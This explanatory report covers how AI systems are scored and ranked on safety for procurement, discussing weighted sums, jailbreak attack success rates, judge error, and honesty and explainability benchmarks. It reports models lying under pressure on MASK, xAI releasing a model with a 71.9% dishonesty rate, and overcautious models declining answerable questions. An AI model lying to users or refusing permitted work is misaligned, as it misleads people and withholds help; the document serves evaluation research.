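# How to score hard-to-measure safety attributes when comparing competing AI systems

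## What it takes to rank AI systems on safety

Ranking AI systems on safety means ordering them by how well they do on attributes such as robustness, honesty and explainability. Unlike price, these attributes have no agreed unit, so the evaluator must first turn test results and expert opinions into scores, then decide how much each score should count.

Public buyers rank AI systems on safety because most governments do not build their own AI and influence it mainly through what they buy. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI" in the public sector. In October 2026, the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, issued AI purchasing rules for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy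 for new contracts*). Companies choosing a supplier face much the same decision, usually in private, and they answer to their customers if a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Rating bodies publish rankings of systems or their developers. Standards agencies do related work. In July 2026, the US agency NIST unveiled a platform that grades models in select areas on exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

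### Three attributes without a unit

A robust system performs consistently and reliably under varied conditions, including unfamiliar data and unforeseen situations. This is close to the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), which puts resistance to deliberate attack under a separate heading, safety and risk. People who test language models often call that resistance robustness too. They usually report it as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that testers get a system to fulfil, so a lower rate is safer. Nobody has a complete list of attacks, so the rate depends on which ones the testers tried and how long they kept trying. It also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure.

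A system is honest if it asserts only what it holds to be true and doesn't try to mislead. Checking its answers against the facts measures accuracy, which is different because a system may give a false answer out of ignorance or can mislead by leaving something out of a true one. To tell a lie from a mistake, testers need to establish what the system held to be true, and the evidence for that is indirect.

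Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. McCormack and Bendechache found no agreement on what counts as an explanation of a black-box model, one whose inner workings people cannot interpret directly. Engineers and lawyers also want different things explained. Researchers have raised concerns about the limits of popular techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Some scores that seem to measure explainability measure disclosure instead. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores what developers make publicly available, and a developer could publish a great deal about a model whose individual decisions nobody can understand.

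Fairness, by contrast, had many established metrics in the 63 publications that McCormack and Bendechache reviewed, though they still complained that standards and benchmarks were missing. Regulation doesn't supply a common measure either. Under the EU's AI Act, as they describe it, suppliers of high-risk systems must document their metrics and thresholds for accuracy and robustness, and explain why those metrics suit the system. Two suppliers could presumably both comply while using different metrics, and a buyer would then be unable to compare their systems from the documents.

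### The weighted sum

Buyers and raters commonly combine their scores by a weighted sum. It is a simple form of multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing among options judged on several criteria at once. A criterion is one attribute on which the rival systems receive scores, such as honesty. With n criteria, a system's total V is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v₁ is the system's score on the first criterion, typically from 0 to 100, and w₁ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the total between 0 and 100 as well. A weight sets how many points on one criterion make up for a point on another, which is not quite the same thing as how important the criterion sounds.

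The formula is valid only under certain conditions, which the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) sets out for civil servants. The scores must be on an interval scale, where equal differences between scores represent equal differences in the attribute being measured. A panel that rates systems poor, fair or good is using only an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. Coding those ratings as 1, 2 and 3 and adding them up assumes that the step from poor to fair equals the step from fair to good, which the panel hasn't measured.

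The trade-off between any two criteria must also stay the same whatever the level of a third. Safety attributes may well break this condition. Suppose a buyer would give up some robustness for better explanations, but only if the system is honest, since a dishonest system's explanations are of little use. The trade-off between robustness and explainability then depends on honesty, and no fixed set of weights can represent it. According to the Government Analysis Function, the warning sign is a participant who answers "it depends" to a question about preferences. It advises reworking the criteria before using a more complicated formula.

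Even when both conditions hold, the weighted sum lets a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another, which a buyer may not want for safety. The usual fix is a minimum score that excludes any system below it, whatever its other scores. Outranking methods are also designed for cases where strength on one criterion should not offset weakness on another, but they only rank the systems and don't measure how far ahead the winner is.

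Systems can be given absolute or relative scores. Absolute scoring compares a system with fixed reference levels, regardless of which other systems compete. The levels that earn the lowest and highest scores are called anchors. Relative scoring compares a system with its competitors, for example with the best one. The UK Treasury's analysts use a relative method in light-touch exercises. In *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, the best option on each criterion gets 100, the worst gets 0 and the rest fall in between. Public buyers often score price relatively too, deriving each bidder's points from the lowest price offered. The Cabinet Office advises them to be wary of this in its *Guidance on Assessing Competitive Tenders* (2024), warning that it could harm value for money.

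### Systems P and Q

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the steps. System P has an explainability rating of 60 out of 100 and an attack success rate of 4%. System Q has a rating of 80 and a rate of 6%. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Neither does here, because Q is easier to explain but P is harder to attack, so the buyer has to trade explainability against resistance to attack.

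The explainability ratings already run from 0 to 100, so they go into the sum unchanged. The attack success rates need converting. Suppose the buyer scores robustness on an absolute scale, with anchors at 0%, which gets 100 points, and 20%, which gets 0. Between these anchors, the score falls by 5 points for each percentage point of successful attacks. Both criteria get a weight of 0.5.

| Step | System P | System Q |
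|---|---|---|
| Explainability score | 60 | 80 |
| Attack success rate | 4% | 6% |
| Robustness score | 100 × (20 − 4) / 20 = 80 | 100 × (20 − 6) / 20 = 70 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75 |

Q wins by 75 to 70. Its 20-point lead on explainability adds 10 points to its margin, and its 10-point deficit on robustness takes away 5. Q could have done much worse under attack without losing. At a rate of 8%, twice P's, it would score 60 on robustness and tie. A buyer who chose equal weights may not have meant to accept that. The totals are on an interval scale, so the 5-point gap is meaningful but the ratio between them is not, and nobody can conclude that Q is 7% safer.

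The buyer chose the 20% anchor, and a different one would have given different points. Relative scoring needs no anchor, but the points then depend on which systems are compared. Under the Treasury's light-touch method, P would get 100 for robustness and Q would get 0, and the same would happen if their rates were 4% and 4.1%. If the buyer instead copies the common price formula and divides the lowest rate by each system's own, P gets 100 and Q gets 100 × 4/6, or about 67. If a third system then enters with a rate of 2%, P drops to 50 and Q to 33, though neither has changed. This dependence makes rank reversal possible, which is a change in the order of two systems caused by adding or removing another.

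### How a public tender works

A public tender is a competition for a government contract. Under the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, the buyer must publish its award criteria in advance, describe how it will assess bids against them, and indicate their relative importance through percentages, a ranking or a verbal description. A small panel then scores the bids. *How to evaluate bids* (2022), from the Government Commercial Agency, tells evaluators to mark each bid against the criteria and not against the other bids. It also has a moderator from outside the panel bring the individual marks to a consensus score. The buyer must send every losing bidder its own scores and the winner's, with reasons for both, according to the government's training manual *Module 7* (2024). The buyer must then wait at least eight working days before signing the contract. If a losing bidder sues and notifies the buyer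 within that time, the contract is automatically blocked unless a court lifts the block. If the court finds a breach, it can award damages or order the buyer to assess the bids again, according to the government's *Guidance* on remedies.

A public tender leaves a record of how the supplier was chosen, which a company's private meeting does not. A researcher who obtains the criteria, weights and scores can recalculate the totals with another formula and see whether the winner changes. The arithmetic is the same for chatbots as for road repairs, so tenders unrelated to AI are also evidence about how scoring formulas behave. They are weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because engineers may agree on the quality of a road far more readily than any panel agrees on explainability. Access is also a problem, because the detailed letters go to the bidders and not to the public.

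Disputes reveal some of that detail, because a losing supplier has a financial reason to look for flaws. In the United States, suppliers take many of these disputes to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog. GAO received 1,688 cases in the 2025 fiscal year. It decided 380 protests on the merits and upheld 53 of them, or 14% (GAO, 2025). The first ground it listed for upholding protests was unreasonable technical evaluation.

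In one upheld protest, the Air Force had told bidders for a satellite terminal contract that their equipment must be certified by the time they submitted proposals. It then gave the order to a $180 million bid whose terminal would need recertifying, over a $300 million bid from ATP Gov whose terminal already qualified. ATP told GAO that it would have offered a different and more capable terminal had it known that certification could wait. The change in the standard therefore affected which terminals the Air Force was offered, as well as how it judged them. A researcher who saw only the final evaluation could not have discovered the effect on what was offered.

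The 14% doesn't measure how often buyers score badly. Most awards are never protested, and many protests end early because the agency voluntarily takes corrective action, without having to report why.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Q's win over P depends on measurements, a formula and several choices by the buyer, and no one kind of evidence can test them all. Measurement studies can show whether rates of 4% and 6% would keep the same order with other attacks or another judge, and whether a rating of 80 really indicates a more explainable system. Mathematical proofs can establish what a formula can do with given inputs, for instance whether adding a third system that loses can still reverse the order of P and Q. Finding out how often such reversals happen requires re-analyses of real tenders and leaderboards. Published safety ratings show which weights and scales raters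 choose in practice, at least where raters disclose their method. Court rulings show only which faults in scoring judges have found serious enough to breach the buyer's duty. Trials in which people score options under different procedures can test whether a buyer who switched procedures would choose any better.

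## Measurement studies of robustness scores

The weighted sum took the attack success rates of systems P and Q, 4% and 6%, as given. Rates like these come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for using such rates to claim that one system is safer than another. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and each must be a valid measurement of that quantity.

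They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old one were alive after three. These figures don't show which drug is better because survival was measured at different times, and recruiting more patients wouldn't fix that. They write that no reasonable medical study would contain this mistake, but red-teaming studies often contain its equivalent.

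### The number of tries

The goals behind an attack success rate are usually harmful requests from a fixed list, and the testers decide how many tries to allow at each one. Some allow one. Others allow many and count the goal as fulfilled if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The same system facing the same request therefore has a success rate of 1% when scored on a single try and 98% when scored on whether any of 392 tries succeeds.

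Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and that a rival method succeeded on 31%. Their method had 392 tries at each goal, while the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these two numbers can't show which method is better, though they don't claim that the rival is.

They re-ran parts of two published studies to see how much the extra tries contributed. In the first re-run, they asked Llama 2 models the same 100 requests under 49 different settings, 49 times each. On the 13B model, the one-try success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more random. The randomness gave many previously hopeless requests a small chance of success on each try, which adds up over 49 tries.

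The second study, by Chu and colleagues, compared 17 attack methods with a baseline of unaltered requests. The methods got about 50 tries per goal, while the baseline got one and had a success rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the baseline 50 tries, at a more random setting, its success rate rose to 83%. In the original study, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The re-run used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable either.

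Both examples compare attack methods, whereas a buyer compares systems. Giving P and Q the same number of tries removes the mismatch, but their ranking may still depend on that number. Suppose P has a 4% chance of failing each time any request is tried, while Q always fails on 6 requests in 100 and never on the rest. P's failure rate is 4% with one try per request, 7.8% with two and 87% with 50, while Q's stays at 6%. One try is closer to what an ordinary user does and 50 to what a determined attacker does, so the buyer has to decide which matters.

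*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of reversal between two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that was behind at one try was ahead by the 15th. To estimate the success rate at high numbers of tries without running them all, the researchers fitted a curve to how the chance of success varies across requests. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the formula above to each request separately gave an average error of 12 points, partly because it sets the chance of success to zero for any request that never succeeded in 100 tries.

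In their results, the choice of attack also reverses which of two systems looks more robust. At 1,000 tries and with the same judge, one method succeeded on 72% of goals against GPT-4.1-mini and 99% against Llama 3.1 8B. Another succeeded on 98% and 93%, respectively. The first method's developers had trained the version used here on an earlier Llama model, which may explain why it did so well against Llama 3.1 8B. A buyer who tests with a single method could easily be measuring how closely that method fits each system.

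### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

Even when success rates are meant to measure the same quantity, they may not be valid measurements of it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first try without any attack, and in some categories the share was above 80%. Many were innocuous, such as one asking for an explanation of the paid subscription model of adult websites. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven others were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

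Requests like these penalise a system for being helpful. If a fifth of a test set is harmless, a system that answers every harmless question and refuses every harmful one has a 20% attack success rate, while a system that refuses everything has a rate of zero. The choice of test set also matters when the requests are harmful. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, applied the same attacks to requests from two well-known sets and found that one model's non-refusal rate was 58% on one set and 43% on the other.

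### Judge error

Testers with thousands of answers to check usually leave the verdict to an automated judge, often another language model. Let α be the true attack success rate, the share of goals on which the system really does what the attacker wanted. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share α of all cases and contribute TPR × α to the reported rate. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR × (1 − α). With one try per goal, therefore,

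expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both truly fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True rate α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
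| Judge's accuracy | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 |
| Expected rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge is more inclined to call the second system's answers harmful, and an overall accuracy figure hides this completely.

A far better judge could still rank P and Q in the wrong order, because true failures are rare and most answers are harmless ones that the judge could wrongly flag. Suppose the judge catches 90% of true failures on both systems but wrongly flags 3% of P's harmless answers and 1% of Q's. P's expected measured failure rate is then 6.5% and Q's is 6.3%, even though P truly fails less often. The judge is about 97% accurate on P and 98% on Q.

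Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found differences of this kind at rates close to P's and Q's. They ran eight automated judges on 520 answers from each of two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, collected under the same attack. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and found 22 successes on Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 on Llama 3 (5.0%), which is no real difference. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, put the rates at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. It caught 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, mostly because it missed misinformation. Another judge, OpenAI's moderation tool, put the rates at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. It flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the researcher hadn't, and 32 of those were refusals.

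The other six judges put the two models within a point of each other, and the HarmBench classifier's gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The hand labels come from one person, who could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. A buyer who writes a definition can't be sure the judge will apply it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found they were unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition departed from their own.

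Few published cases show whether a change of judge reverses the order of systems, and they conflict. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a rule-based judge gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku a rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models with eight attack methods and three judges, and found that the scores varied widely between judges but the order of the models stayed the same. Averaged over the attacks, Llama 2 scored 45%, 15% and 10% under the three judges and Vicuna scored 87%, 28% and 47%, with Qwen3 in between every time.

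In Bin Safi's study, eight judges scored the same 900 answers from a Qwen model, and the share they counted as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. All eight also scored 900 answers from a Gemma model and rated it safer than Qwen. Human labels, however, put the rates at 27% for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. The human samples were small, so Gemma may still be safer, but the eight judges could also be making the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents some kinds of request on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

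That study compared the four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. The result needs some discounting because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that judges easily get right. The variation between systems is more informative for a buyer. On one type of test, the same judge correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

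Judge errors also accumulate with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 39% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found success on every request, a language model with stricter instructions found it on 50%, and an informal check by hand found it on about 42%. Some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues reached by repetition may also be judge error, though nobody has measured how much.

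If testers know the error rates, they can undo the damage. Solving the formula for α gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems in the table, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both equal to 0.50. A buyer can use the same algebra to adjust a threshold, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with a maximum failure rate. To exclude any system that truly fails more than 5% of the time, the buyer would have to set the limit on the judge's reported rate at 19% for the first system and 33% for the second.

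Estimating the error rates requires hand-labelled answers from each system, and many of them when failures are rare. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 answers but had only 26 successful attacks on Llama 3 from which to estimate how often the judges missed one.

### Rare failures

A system with no recorded failures may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For the 520 prompts in the popular AdvBench set, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

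Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a system that does fail would pass such a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

Kaur uses these figures both to defend benchmarks and to criticise them. When the question is whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. A single failure would be more informative, favouring the higher rate by about 1.5. For failure rates below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts could not double the odds in favour of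 a rate half as high. Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. This is a serious limit on what any robustness score can cover, because the rarest failures may be the ones a buyer fears most.

Comparing two systems' failure rates takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 1%. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%. By the same formula, comparing P and Q takes about 1,465 prompts per system, or fewer if both answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

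All of these numbers assume independent trials, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. When an expert adapts each attempt to the previous answer, Kaur counts even a hundred attempts as one trial.

The bound also covers only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge detects one in five real successes, finding none in 520 prompts bounds the true rate at about 2.9% instead of 0.57%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a reported rate of zero sets no bound if nobody knows what share the judge detects. One of Bin Safi's judges found no harmful compliance in the 900 Gemma answers, missing all 128 cases that a stronger judge had found. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the answers, because most were plain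 refusals that both recognised.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of P and Q would use the same goals, verified as harmful, with the same range of attacks and number of tries per goal. It would also report the judge's true positive and false positive rates for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues allow procedures to differ. Testing a system for toxic language in English and French takes different prompts, but the results can be comparable if the definition of toxic language is the same. Using the same procedure does not guarantee comparable results, for instance if one developer has trained its system on the test questions.

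Few published rates meet these requirements, but testing has some value even when they aren't met. A confirmed failure shows that a system can fail in that way, whatever the counting rule, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism. A buyer could reasonably exclude a system because of one sufficiently bad failure. A rival with no known failures isn't necessarily safer, since its testers may have tried less hard.

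Buyers who have only an automated judge can at least run a second one, as Wan and colleagues suggest, and check whether the ranking stays the same. If P and Q swap places, buyers have little reason to give them different robustness scores. The scale with anchors at 0% and 20% converted their gap of 2 percentage points into scores of 80 for P and 70 for Q, and it would have produced the same scores even if the judge had caused the whole gap.

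## Measurement studies of honesty and explainability scores

A judge can usually tell from the answer alone whether an attack succeeded, but a lie and an honest mistake can look identical. It is therefore easy to design an honesty test that fails to separate being right, admitting ignorance and saying what one believes. Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for its Mythos Preview model includes separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises, lying under pressure and invented inputs. A buyer with a single honesty criterion has to choose among such tests or combine them.

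### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a system says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The testers ask the question neutrally three times and, if it is a yes-or-no question, add two related ones. Consistent answers count as the system's belief. In a separate conversation, a human-written prompt gives the system a reason to say something false. A language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

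Suppose the pressure prompt asks for a press statement that would look better with a lower poverty rate. A system that said 11.4% when asked neutrally and writes 4% in the statement has lied. A system that says 9% both times is inaccurate but honest, and one that leaves the figure out is evasive. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the system's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. They choose scenarios in which the answer could plausibly deceive someone, rather than checking intent in each case. The test covers only false statements, so a system can mislead by omission without losing points.

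Among the models tested in early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ran from 13% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. The headline honesty score is 1 minus this share, which counts evasion as not lying. It does the same when a system has no consistent belief. Llama 3.2 1B therefore has the best score in the full results:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
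|---|---|---|
| Honest | 13.9% | 47.6% |
| Lied | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| Evaded or had no consistent belief | 73.0% | 25.8% |
| Headline score (no lie) | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Honest share of honest and lying answers | 13.9 / 27.0 = 51% | 47.6 / 74.2 = 64% |
| Accuracy of beliefs | 23.0% | 82.2% |

Excluding evasions and missing beliefs reverses the ranking. A reader suggested this kind of score in the online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, and one of the benchmark's creators replied that dropping different examples for different models might make the comparison unfair, and that a wholly evasive model tells no lies. That is a reasonable defence of the headline score as a measure of lying, but a buyer who wants straight answers also needs to know the share of honest responses.

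The number of runs also affects which model appears more honest. In a single run, Llama 3.1 8B lied on 23.5% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Over ten runs of each prompt, Llama lied at least once on 46.7% and Claude on 42.1%.

Scores have since risen a lot. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the top headline score in October 2026 was 96.28%. Scale Labs gives two models different ranks only if enough confidence intervals don't overlap, so Claude Sonnet 4 shares first place with a score of 95.33%, plus or minus 2.29 points. On the same leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82% when it reasons before answering and 72% when it doesn't, so a buyer should test the setting it plans to use.

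Critics doubt that the test measures dishonesty. A reader of Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49*, a newsletter that presented the results, argued that more capable models may just be better at taking on whatever role a prompt implies. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched their classification in 83.6% of cases. But a model that had been playing a role would also admit afterward that its answer was false, so this result mostly rules out honest mistakes.

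xAI has since changed its grading in line with the objection. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) put the dishonesty rate at 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20, on a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then gave 0.67%, on a version that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the fall came from the model. On the new version, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%, so the later model did slightly worse. Turned into an honesty score, that is 98.1%, which looks better than the 95.4% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results. A buyer who ranked the two on these numbers would be comparing two counting rules.

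Which rule is better depends on how the buyer will use the system. If a company instructs its chatbot to hide a product defect, the customer is misled whether or not the chatbot is playing a role, and the original rule counts this as dishonest. The stricter definition suits a buyer who writes the instructions and wants to know whether the system will deceive them. MASK may matter less for a coding tool. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI made this argument in 2025 when it released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the 50% limit in its own safety framework.

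### Guessing and declining

A system that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test this for the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. The system has no search tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then

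hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The correct answers are missing from the denominator. The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the system gave a wrong answer, and it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Two hypothetical systems, X and Y, show the difference on 100 questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 15 |
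| Declined | 8 | 45 |
| Wrong share of all questions | 12% | 15% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 12 / 92 = 13% | 15 / 55 = 27% |
| Hallucination rate | 12 / 20 = 60% | 15 / 60 = 25% |

X gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Y, so it would score higher under any rule that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. But ranking by hallucination rate puts Y first by a wide margin.

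In the first results, from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, though both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but answered only 16% correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Multiplying it by the share of those questions shows that a user would get about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions from GPT-5, 39 from Grok 4 and 22 from Claude 4.5 Haiku.

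The hallucination rate is most useful to a buyer who will mostly ask questions that no system has the answers to, such as questions about the buyer's own files. If X and Y behaved as they did in the test, X would invent answers to 60 of every 100 such questions and Y to 25. The rate also suits a system that should pass a question to a search engine or a colleague when it doesn't have the answer. For a system that answers general questions with nobody checking, the percentage of all questions it answers wrongly is a better measure of harm. A reader who sees only the answers given, and wants to know how far to trust one, needs the percentage of those answers that are wrong.

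Other tests define hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates it as a share of all questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.80% of questions correctly, but Llama declined to answer more often, so its hallucination rate was 30.00%, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. With Artificial Analysis's denominator, the rates would be 49% and 96%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that combines knowledge and guessing:

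Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so X scores 68 and Y scores 25. In the 2025 results, a system that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a later version could halve the penalty. No real system came close to declining everything, but a supplier that knew the formula would have an incentive to make its system more cautious.

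Measuring excessive caution requires questions the system should answer as well as ones it should decline, and *Know2Guess* (2026) includes both. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94% of the first group and 4% of the second. A buyer who compared only the rates of correct refusal would choose Qwen3-8B, the less useful system.

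Tests without search tools may also poorly predict how systems perform with them. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for some older models on separate sets of questions, one answered with search and one without. GPT-5 led Claude 4.5 Opus by 25.2 percentage points without search (55.8% to 30.6%), but by only 4.5 points with it (77.7% to 73.2%).

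### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Explainability measurement is far less developed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist. Explainability combines two properties that need different tests. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and useful if it helps a person with a task, such as catching an error. A simple explanation can be useful without being faithful, while a complete list of a model's internal calculations would be faithful but useless to most people.

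Researchers usually test faithfulness on explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six such methods on the same models and found that they often disagreed about which input features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. One of their measures is the share of top features that two methods have in common. If one method lists income, debt and age as the main reasons for a refused loan, and another lists income, postcode and occupation, the overlap is one in three. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their work, and many settled them by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

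The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one input, while SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features, so they measure somewhat different things. But the disagreement lets a supplier choose the method that gives the most presentable explanation.

A metric of faithfulness might settle the matter, but the metrics have problems of their own. A common one, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), deletes the supposedly important words one after another and averages the fall in the model's confidence. A bigger fall counts as a more faithful explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that the lowest and highest possible scores differ between models, which makes comparisons across models unreliable. Their remedy is to rescale each score between its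 model's own limits:

normalised score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Suppose one system scores 0.35 on a possible range of 0.1 to 0.4, while another scores 0.45 on a possible range of 0.1 to 0.9. The second looks more faithful, but when each score is normalised to its range, the first scores 0.83 and the second 0.44. In the experiments, this correction sometimes changed the results radically. A buyer comparing suppliers would face this problem, because the metric was more informative for comparing two explanations of one model than for comparing explanations of two models.

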